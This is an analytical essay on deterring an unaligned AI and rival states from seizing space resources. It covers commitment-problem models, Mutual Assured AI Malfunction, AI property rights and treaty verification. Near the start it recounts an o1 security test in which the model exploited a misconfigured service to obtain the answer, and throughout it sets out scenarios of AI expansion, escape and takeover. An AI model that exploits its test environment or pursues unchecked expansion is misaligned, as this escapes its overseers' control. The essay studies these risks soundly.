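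He also expects at least some AIs to want all the energy they can get, because training AI to solve hard problems rewards persistence, and a company whose AI was content with very little would build another. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured service on the test system and used it to start a new copy of the software that revealed the answer. This shows persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting the Sun's whole output. His point about competition is stronger, because it requires only one AI that keeps expanding.

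The argument applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would power every human body, so an AI that cared even slightly could spare the energy to keep everyone alive. He does not believe that companies know how to make an AI care, but he treats that as a separate argument. He mentions one possible answer, an international treaty to shut down all development of superintelligence.

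If he is right, human holdings are not safe even if nobody invades Earth. The sunlight people depend on crosses space that nobody owns, and an AI could block it just by building there. To protect their existing holdings, humans would have to deter the AI from building in at least that part of the frontier.

The AI would lose little by leaving the gap open, which could make this easier. If closing the gap gained the AI only 4.5 × 10^-10 of its income, a 1% chance of losing one ten-millionth of that income would be reason enough to leave it open. Humans would need to threaten very little damage to deter the AI, but they would have to be able to inflict it on a superintelligence that controlled most of the Sun's energy.

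## Whether deterrence can cover unclaimed resources too

No single asteroid is worth a war, but a rival that takes most of them will be far stronger and can make demands it could not make before. A party that is falling behind may therefore threaten war over resources it has never held, or start one while it still can.

### Why a rising party cannot reassure its rival

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be some division that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A party that expects to grow stronger will later have a reason to break today's deal, and nobody can force it to keep the deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that several apparently different kinds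 of war share this mechanism, and that it requires a large and rapid shift in power.

In the simplest version, one party's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ and then stay there. A war destroys a share d of everything at stake, and the winner takes the rest. If both parties care about the long run, the declining party prefers to fight now when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what it would lose by bargaining later from a weaker position, and the right side is what the war would destroy.

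Suppose 100 units are at stake, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the rising party's chance of winning is about to go from 20% to 60%. A war now would leave 80 units, which the declining party has an 80% chance of winning, so fighting is worth 64 to it. If the declining party waits, the rising party will expect 48 from a war and will accept nothing less. That leaves at most 52 for the declining party, which is less than 64, so it fights now.

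Both parties would do better with a permanent split of 70 to 30 than with a war now, from which the declining party could expect 64 and the rising party 16. But the rising party would stop accepting 30 once it could expect 48 by fighting, and both know this in advance. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 40%, it could later insist on just 32, and the declining party would accept that. With these numbers, the rising party's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points to cause a war.

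Fearon stresses that the declining party attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the American-led war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the region's oil would have given it leverage over a country that depended on oil. Safe borders therefore don't remove the motive for a preventive war, which is why the argument matters for a frontier.

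Fearon also applies this argument to 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, their ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear produced the war by itself, since the Germans at first hoped Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

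### How a frontier changes the calculation

A frontier increases what is at stake but adds little to what a war on Earth would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy 40 of Earth's 100 units. If only Earth's resources are at stake, the share destroyed, d, is 40%, and only a shift of more than 67 percentage points would make a preventive war worthwhile. If another 1,000 units lie outside Earth, d falls to 3.6%, and a shift of 4 points is enough. A large frontier could therefore undermine deterrence that had kept the peace for decades.

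This assumes that the winner could still reach the frontier after the war. It also values cities only as resources. A government that cares mainly about keeping its people alive would not regard the loss of 40% of Earth as a 3.6% loss.

Whether the parties fight also depends on how quickly the balance of power shifts. Fearon studied land that makes its owner stronger, and found that the parties never fight over it if each small transfer changes the balance only slightly. The rising party takes a little at a time, and its rival always does just as well by accepting as by fighting. Powell showed that war in this setting requires a sudden shift, such as the capture of a mountain pass that by itself raises the chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d), where d is the share of everything that a war destroys. If d is a fifth, the chance must rise by at least 25 percentage points. Finland refused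 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Claiming one asteroid would usually add little to a rival's power, but gaining control of the only cheap launch system might add a lot at once, much like seizing a mountain pass. Very fast growth could also shift power suddenly, because a rival whose industry doubles every month can go from negligible to dominant before a slow government decides how to respond.

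The same condition makes the starting point of the AI case less secure. Suppose humans expect an unaligned AI's chance of winning a war to rise from 1% to 80% as it expands in space. They would then prefer to fight it immediately if the war would destroy less than 44% of everything at stake. The AI's 1 unit is safe only if the AI can make a war that destructive, or if humans do not foresee the rise in its chance of winning.

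### What a threat against expansion needs

To deter a rival from expanding, a party needs a defined limit, a way to detect when the rival crosses it, knowledge of who did so, the means to reach a target, and the willingness to bear retaliation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay about threats against AI projects, includes most of these conditions in a checklist. They are harder to meet for industry far from Earth.

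A threat meant to protect unclaimed resources must set a clear limit. A ban on self-copying factories beyond Earth orbit would be fairly clear, unlike a demand that nobody take "too much". The limit must also leave time to respond. If industry doubles every month and a response takes a year, the threatening party has to set the limit at 1/4,096 of the size it considers dangerous. Industry that small may look like an ordinary mine, and few governments would go to war over it.

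Launches from Earth are hard to hide, but their purpose is easier to disguise. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a RAND report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas on military moves in Earth orbit, describes how satellites that approach others for surveillance can look as if they are moving into position to attack. The United States has manoeuvred such surveillance satellites since at least 2014, and Russia has practised close approaches since at least 2013. It might be just as hard to tell a machine that only mines an asteroid from one that also copies itself.

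A party can destroy a factory without knowing who owns it, but it must identify the owner to punish them. An unaligned AI could work through human-owned companies without their government knowing about the AI. Retaliation would then fall on a state that had not chosen to break the limit.

Distance is the biggest obstacle. NASA's DART spacecraft took ten months to reach the small asteroid it hit in 2022, which was much closer than the main belt. Industry that doubled every month would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The threatening party would do better to strike launch sites or other property on Earth, but that works only while the distant industry needs supplies from Earth, or if its owner has something on Earth that it would hate to lose.

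The rival must also believe the threat. Any party would like its rivals to think it would fight for the frontier, so they learn nothing from a mere announcement. In Fearon's model, such announcements do not change the risk of war. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A party can make its threat more believable through expensive actions such as building weapons or mobilising troops, but some of these actions bring war closer.

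A threat against expansion is therefore most likely to work at the launch pad, where a rival's first steps are visible, its equipment is within reach, and the owner is usually known. Once the industry in space can supply itself, a threat has to rely on whatever the rival still values on Earth.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-developed plan for deterring growth instead of conquest is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that came close to superintelligence. Such a rival might soon be able to dominate everyone else, even if it had only run its own computers on its own territory and taken nothing from anyone.

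Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the plan with what amounts to Fearon's argument. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Their main example of a limit is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A state that saw a rival start one could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, then strike data centres if these failed.

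Critics doubt that states could define and monitor such a limit. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the line is clear. MIRI points out that each new model speeds up AI research a little more, so a state could approach full automation without ever clearly crossing the line. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to know when to carry out the threat before it can use the threat to win inspections.

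AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that counting chips and data centres may miss progress that comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to such improvements. A state that relies on counting hardware might overlook a breakthrough, or attack a rival that was only building an ordinary cloud service.

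Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The cyberattack comparison is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is sudden and everybody notices it, while growth has no single moment that stands out in this way.

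Another dispute is over what sabotage could achieve. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains and on companies with poor security. Protecting all this would itself slow a project down.

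Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or suffers an attack, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 units to a state, and sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time. Trying is still worth 100 units on average, so the state will try if the project costs less than that. To deter it, rivals would have to make failure almost certain or threaten something besides the project. MIRI warns that threatening wider punishment would be much more likely to lead to escalation.

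Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite the threat of sabotage. They argue that the threat would still make it spend money on protection and favour less alarming methods, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They answer the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive by arguing that bidding for total dominance is itself coercive and that stopping it is self-defence.

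The arguments on both sides remain largely theoretical. Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI and deterrence. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates MAIM's chances if the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the plan works. The estimates are personal guesses, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

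MAIM's targets are also easier to attack than distant industry would be, because the data centres are on Earth. MIRI would set the limit at an earlier stage, such as the factories that make advanced chips. The equivalent for space would be a limit on launches.

### Whether holdings stay safe after the race is lost

Threats that fail to protect unclaimed resources may still protect Earth. Suppose the rival would gain 1 unit by seizing Earth, and humans could do 2 units of damage in return.

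| Rival's wealth | Damage humans can do | Gain from seizing Earth | Result of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000,000, with strong defences | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

In the first two rows, deterrence holds however rich the rival becomes, because wealth changes neither the gain nor the damage. Deterrence fails once the rival's defences cut the damage below 1. The rival would not buy defences just to escape deterrence if they cost more than the 0.5 it would gain. But it might already have them against another enemy, or its technology might have made them very cheap.

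The damage humans can threaten could also fall even if the rival builds no defences, because humans can threaten only what they can reach. A rival that had moved nearly all its industry to the asteroids might have less than 1 unit within range. But solar collectors are fragile, and a rival with more of them has more to lose. If humans could destroy 0.1% of a rival's wealth, they could do 1,000 units of damage to a rival with 1,000,000 units.

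Powell describes another way deterrence can fail, in which a party attacks to end the expense of maintaining it. Suppose the rival spends 0.1 units a year guarding against a human attack. At a discount rate of 5%, spending that amount forever has a present cost of 2 units. If seizing Earth would end the expense, the total gain is 3 units, and the rival attacks even though humans can still do 2 units of damage. Humans, meanwhile, face rising costs because they have to keep improving their weapons to threaten the same damage against better defences.

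Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. The nuclear power could keep its missile control systems disconnected from any network. Swarms of tiny drones sent to block the missiles would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. That gives a government with cities a strong reason not to attack. An unaligned AI with most of its industry in space would have no cities, and might accept losing the few machines it had left on Earth.

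A rival might also become so rich that it no longer cared about Earth. Delaney distinguishes between being sure to win and being able to win while giving up and risking almost nothing. A dominant United States might leave China alone because a confrontation would divert resources from its own growth, sacrifice trade and put American cities at some risk. A rival busy claiming the solar system could have similar reasons to leave Earth for later or forget about it.

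But a small prize is safe only if an attacker would lose more than it gained by taking it. Goa was tiny compared with India, but India still took it from Portugal in about two days in December 1961, when Portugal could not defend it. Earth is also not small by every measure, since it has about half the total mass of the solar system's rocky planets. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to spare Earth once it could gain more than it lost by taking it.

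### When threats over the frontier endanger the peace at home

Suppose a party would lose 50 units if its rival took the frontier and 200 if the two went to war. A threat that made the rival back down nine times out of ten would be worth making, because it would reduce the party's expected loss from 50 to 20. It would also create a 10% chance of war between parties that otherwise had no reason to attack each other.

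False alarms could make the threat do more harm than good. If the party had a 2% chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival had crossed the line, and always acted on that conclusion, the total chance of war over 20 years would be about 40%. The expected loss would then be 80, more than the party would lose by giving up the frontier.

A threat can also provoke an attack. A party that expects sabotage of its launch sites may attack the saboteur's forces first, and the saboteur, expecting this, may hurry to act before it does. Powell's condition for such a war has the same form as the one for a preventive war. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, no peace is stable once striking first instead of second raises a party's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon thinks an advantage this large is rare, but smaller ones still narrow the range of settlements both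 sides would accept. McClintock and colleagues report that military planners tend to think attackers have the advantage in space, so planners may overestimate the gain from striking first.

The losing side has the strongest reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that the commitment problem adds significantly to the risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, which might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their best models. A nuclear power without cheap rockets could make the same choice about space if it saw its rivals about to build industry there that no longer depended on Earth.

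A believable threat to fight later can also make an early war less likely. In Fearon's model, the declining party attacks early because it knows it will accept worse terms later. If it could commit itself to fighting later instead, its bargaining position would not decline, and it would have no reason to attack now. Weapons that are sure to remain effective as the rival grows would therefore reduce the risk of an early war, while weapons that will soon be obsolete give their owner a reason to attack early.

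The rising party can also reduce the danger by giving away some of its new strength. In Fearon's explanation of the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. The 1911 settlement over Morocco, which gave Germany part of the French Congo, fits this pattern. On a frontier, the leader could hand over rockets or working factories, which its rival would keep even if the leader later broke its other promises.

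## Agreements to divide or freeze unclaimed resources

A side that has pulled ahead can reassure its rival by giving it rockets or factories. Rivals could also agree on how to divide unclaimed resources before anyone races for them, or agree that nobody will take them for now.

### Ways to avoid a race

The simplest agreement divides the frontier in advance. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and *Carving up the future* points out that Spain and Portugal took only 15 months to divide the non-Christian world between them. They had no maps, and nobody was sure that Columbus had found a new continent. Spain got everything west of a line in the Atlantic and Portugal everything east of it, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The treaty excluded land that a Christian monarch already ruled, so it respected the holdings of the rulers who mattered to its signatories.

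A lottery suits resources that are hard to divide, such as a single good landing site. In 1901 the American government held one in Oklahoma instead of another land rush, so owning a fast horse gave no advantage. About 165,000 people registered for 13,000 homesteads. But a state that fears being dominated may not accept a draw that could leave it with nothing.

Parties can also own the resource together. In 1964 the United States and its partners set up Intelsat to run a single worldwide network of communications satellites, with each member owning a share. Another option is to make unused claims lapse, as happens with satellite filings. This prevents hoarding but favours whoever builds fastest, so it would do little to restrain an AI whose industry was growing faster than everyone else's.

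A freeze leaves the question of ownership open and stops anyone from improving their position in the meantime. The best-known example is in Antarctica.

### The Antarctic Treaty

By the late 1940s seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own.

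These nine states and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, no state gives up its claim or has to recognise anyone else's. Nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Other articles ban military bases and nuclear explosions, and let the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time.

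The rule about activities removed the reason to hurry to occupy territory. At the Berlin Conference, the powers had made occupation a test of new coastal claims, but in Antarctica a state that builds ten stations has no better title than a state that builds none. The treaty also required little of its members. The claimants kept their claims on paper, the superpowers could go anywhere on the continent, and inspectors had only a few dozen stations to visit. Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands in 1982, but both stayed in the treaty and neither attacked the other on the Antarctic mainland.

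In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse suggests that a provision for review after 30 years helped make the Antarctic Treaty possible, because the signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. The treaty did not expire at that point, but any of the main parties could then ask for a conference to review it. None has done so.

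The freeze came under strain once governments began to think that Antarctica might contain oil. In 1988 the parties agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but Australia and France withdrew their support the next year. In 1991 the parties banned mining instead, and any party with voting rights under the treaty can ask for a review of the ban from 2048.

Nobody has yet had to give up a profitable mine in Antarctica, so the Antarctic Treaty is weak evidence about whether a similar agreement would hold for resources that would make their first users far richer. It does show that rivals can stop competing over territory without first agreeing on who owns it.

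### Who gains from dividing early

Suppose two equally strong rivals face a race that will give the winner 99% of the frontier and the loser 1%. They could instead take half each.

Whether rivals should agree to an even split depends on how much they value additional resources. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of a party's share is worth the same to it, so going from 1% to 2% matters as much as going from 50% to 100%. A guaranteed half then has a utility of ln 0.5, or −0.69. A race that gives each rival an even chance of ending up with 99% or 1% has an expected utility of ½ ln 0.99 + ½ ln 0.01, or −2.31, about the same as a guaranteed 10% share. Each rival should therefore strongly prefer the even split, and would accept a much smaller guaranteed share rather than race.

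With linear utility, every additional unit is worth as much as the last. The race then gives each rival 50% of the frontier on average, the same share as the agreement, so the agreement saves only the resources that racing would use up. If the race would use up a fifth of the frontier, each rival could expect 40% from it and would gain 10 percentage points by agreeing.

Moorhouse applies the logarithmic case to the United States and China. In his example, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly everything, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. At even odds, each country should value this gamble at only 100 guaranteed units, though an even split would give it 5,000. After each country receives 100 units, they have a surplus of 9,800 to bargain over. The surplus falls to about 6,000 units if one side has a 90% chance of winning,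 and to about 880 if it has a 99% chance.

He argues that both countries should therefore make a deal as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning now, and that next year this is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The surplus today is about 8,400 units. It would grow to about 9,400 if the odds moved to 70% but shrink to about 6,000 if they moved to 90%, for an average of 7,700. The leader might still want to wait for better terms, but the other side could offer it part of the 700 units that would be lost on average by waiting.

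### What an unaligned AI would ask for

Governments probably have diminishing returns to resources, since a tiny part of the Sun's output would meet all their citizens' needs. An unaligned AI might not, for example if it wanted as many paperclips as possible and so valued the last asteroid as much as the first.

With a 90% chance of winning the race, such an AI would expect 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 89% of the frontier. It would reject any smaller offer unless racing wasted a lot of resources. The table shows the smallest shares that an AI with linear utility and humans with logarithmic utility would accept if racing wastes no resources.

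| AI's chance of winning | Least the AI accepts | Least humans accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 63% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 89% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 99% | 98% | 1.0% | 1% |

Humans have a weak bargaining position because they are so afraid of ending up with almost nothing. When the AI is likely to win, they would rather take 2% of the frontier than race. Their position is stronger if a race would use up some of the resources, because the AI would lose some of what it wants too. If racing used up a fifth of the frontier, an AI with a 90% chance of winning would settle for 71% of it.

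William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in *How to Make the Future Better* that the United States should want to share power with China because, when there is a huge amount to share, a guaranteed 80% is far better than an 80% chance of everything and a 20% chance of nothing. An AI that valued resources linearly would be indifferent between the two.

### Plans for dividing space

MacAskill wants to delay large-scale use of space until people better understand what to do with it. Governments could ban taking certain kinds or amounts of resources, or require multilateral approval first. These rules could take effect only when needed, such as after the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or after the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. He thinks governments do not discuss the question seriously because they consider rapid expansion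 into space very unlikely in the next few decades. That belief might make them more willing to accept a rule that applies only if such expansion happens.

But a trigger set at 1% would leave little time. If industry in space doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven months. Governments would need to have the rules and the means of enforcing them ready before the trigger is reached.

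In the essay *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests two approaches. Advocates could push for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" grabs are clearly illegal. Or they could assume that the treaty will break down once space becomes valuable enough, and work out a better system for allocating resources to replace it.

He also wants major new agreements to expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless the parties renew them. His example is Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms, which favoured the United States, were temporary. The American member began with 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreements limited any member to 40%.

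The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) goes furthest towards an actual division. In it, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors recommend, rather than predict, that the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. A supplement on space governance and an epilogue consider who should get the galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington.

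According to the critical essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, people receive property rights over resources in space and can sell them, possibly after a waiting period, so rich people can use their wealth on Earth to buy other people's galaxies. The epilogue reserves 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers allocating resources over time, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. It warns that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion trying to strengthen their positions instead of reducing its risks.

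The essay objects that letting people sell their claims also concentrates ownership. Russians received vouchers for state companies in the 1990s and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up controlling the companies. The essay proposes either banning sales of space resources or allocating only those within 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest to later rounds. One reader replied that people could clone themselves to get more in later rounds.

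Selling could also let an unaligned AI acquire most of the frontier without breaking the agreement, if the AI could own property. Most people have no use for a distant galaxy and might sell theirs for a comfortable life on Earth. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be the obvious buyer.

### Property and contract rights for AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems property rights to make humans safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model humans and a misaligned AI as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can attack the other or leave it alone, and each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

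For example, suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is better whether the other side holds back (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both sides therefore attack and get 1, though both would prefer 3.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose all future trades. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be harmed, like those that protect some animals, would change little.

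In the example, a side gains 2 by attacking a peaceful opponent. Suppose trade would bring each side 0.5 a year, starting next year, and each side values income in any year at 90% of the same income a year earlier. Future trade is worth 4.5 today, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. If the AI's gain from trade fell to 0.1 a year, future trade would be worth only 0.9 to it and it would attack.

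The gain might well fall that far. When a reader asked whether capable AI systems would soon own everything, Salib gave the example of an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. Even if it were better than humans at every task, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for mathematics. The reader doubted that this would last, because an AI economy could keep making cheaper workers until people had nothing worth selling. Salib agreed that there are no guarantees, but expected useful trade to continue for much longer than most people assume.

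He also compared humans to South Korea, which became rich by trading with the much larger American economy. In such a future, AI systems might own almost all property while people lived far better than they do today. This would address concerns about human poverty, but people might still lose control of the future.

An AI with these rights could also acquire unclaimed resources legally. It could earn money, buy launches and own a company that mines asteroids, and American law already lets companies keep what they extract. Humans would have given up the ability to refuse to trade with it, which is one of their main advantages. The reader suggested giving rights only to the first such systems and capping their wealth.

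A cap would make peace less valuable to the AI. In the case with 100 units on Earth and 1,000 outside, trade that doubled an AI's 1 unit would gain it 1 unit, while 1% of the frontier would gain it 10. If its goals are linear, humans may have to offer it part of the frontier to make peace attractive, and a fixed share would at least limit what it could take. Humans would have to give up the least in such a deal while the AI was weak, but they would then have the least reason to offer one.

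### Checking compliance

An agreement about unclaimed resources needs a way to detect cheating. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China track down existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They are expected to miss about 1.5% of the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips, so the agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

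Cheating in space could give a party an advantage much faster than cheating with chips, because factories might be able to copy themselves, which chips do not do. Suppose the parties froze 98.5% of industry in space but missed the remaining 1.5%. If the hidden part doubled every month, it would be as large as the frozen part in about six months.

The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves for another star, to stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Punishment would come too late, since neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years. The nightwatchman would therefore have to be stronger than anyone in its colony, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. Another essay, *A night-watchman ASI as a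 first step toward a great future*, describes a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China centred on a similar system.

Forethought's essay acknowledges that a bad set of rules could become permanent and that one flaw shared by every nightwatchman would put all the colonies at risk. The essay would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the system would enforce only a narrow code. Humans would also have to know how to align a superintelligence, and if they did, they would already have solved much of the problem that an unaligned AI poses.

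### Parties that never signed

Spain and Portugal could not make other countries respect the line they agreed on in 1494, and France, England and the Netherlands founded colonies on both sides of it. The Antarctic Treaty's members handled outsiders better by letting them join. Brazil joined in 1975 and India in 1983, and both gained a vote in 1983 because they were doing serious research in Antarctica. Malaysia attacked the treaty at the United Nations for years as a rich countries' club, then joined in 2011.

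An AI created after states signed an agreement would not have promised to keep it. States could make the AI's owners responsible for what it did, but that would not restrain an AI that had escaped them. Under the plan in *AI 2040*, humans would prepare to trade with escaped AIs instead of treating them purely as enemies. Humans might also set aside part of the frontier for later arrivals, as the seabed rules do for developing countries. But if every new AI received an equal part of this reserve, an AI could gain more by copying itself.

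### When one side pulls ahead

Suppose two parties have agreed to take half the frontier each, and one later becomes the favourite to win a race for it. A party with logarithmic utility should keep the agreement until its chance of winning exceeds about 85%, while one with linear utility should break it once that chance exceeds 50%. If the race would use up a fifth of the frontier, the thresholds rise to about 90% and 63%. An agreement between cautious governments could therefore survive a large shift in power, but the same agreement with an AI that has linear utility would need something else to sustain it.

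Moorhouse proposes that the parties grow in step, so that each can retaliate against small violations before the other has a decisive lead. Similarly, in *AI 2040*, the United States and China confine AI-driven growth to zones that they monitor together, because if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asked what would happen if someone discovered a way to run superintelligence on very little hardware, which would let both governments defect in secret.

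Moorhouse also considers AI systems that would punish their own side for breaking the agreement, and a jointly built, AI-run military that neither side could capture. Each country would have to verify that the other's system worked as promised. He is unsure whether such methods would work but "more hopeful than not".

An agreement is easier to sign if it has an expiry date, but both sides may start racing shortly before it expires to improve their position in the next negotiation. Intelsat's members avoided this, perhaps because none of them could have used a lead in satellites to dominate the others.

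One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Moorhouse's summary of his paper, thought the two countries should jointly build a single superintelligence and each have influence over its goals. There would then be no border in space to enforce. Another reader replied that countries able to cooperate that closely should agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe.
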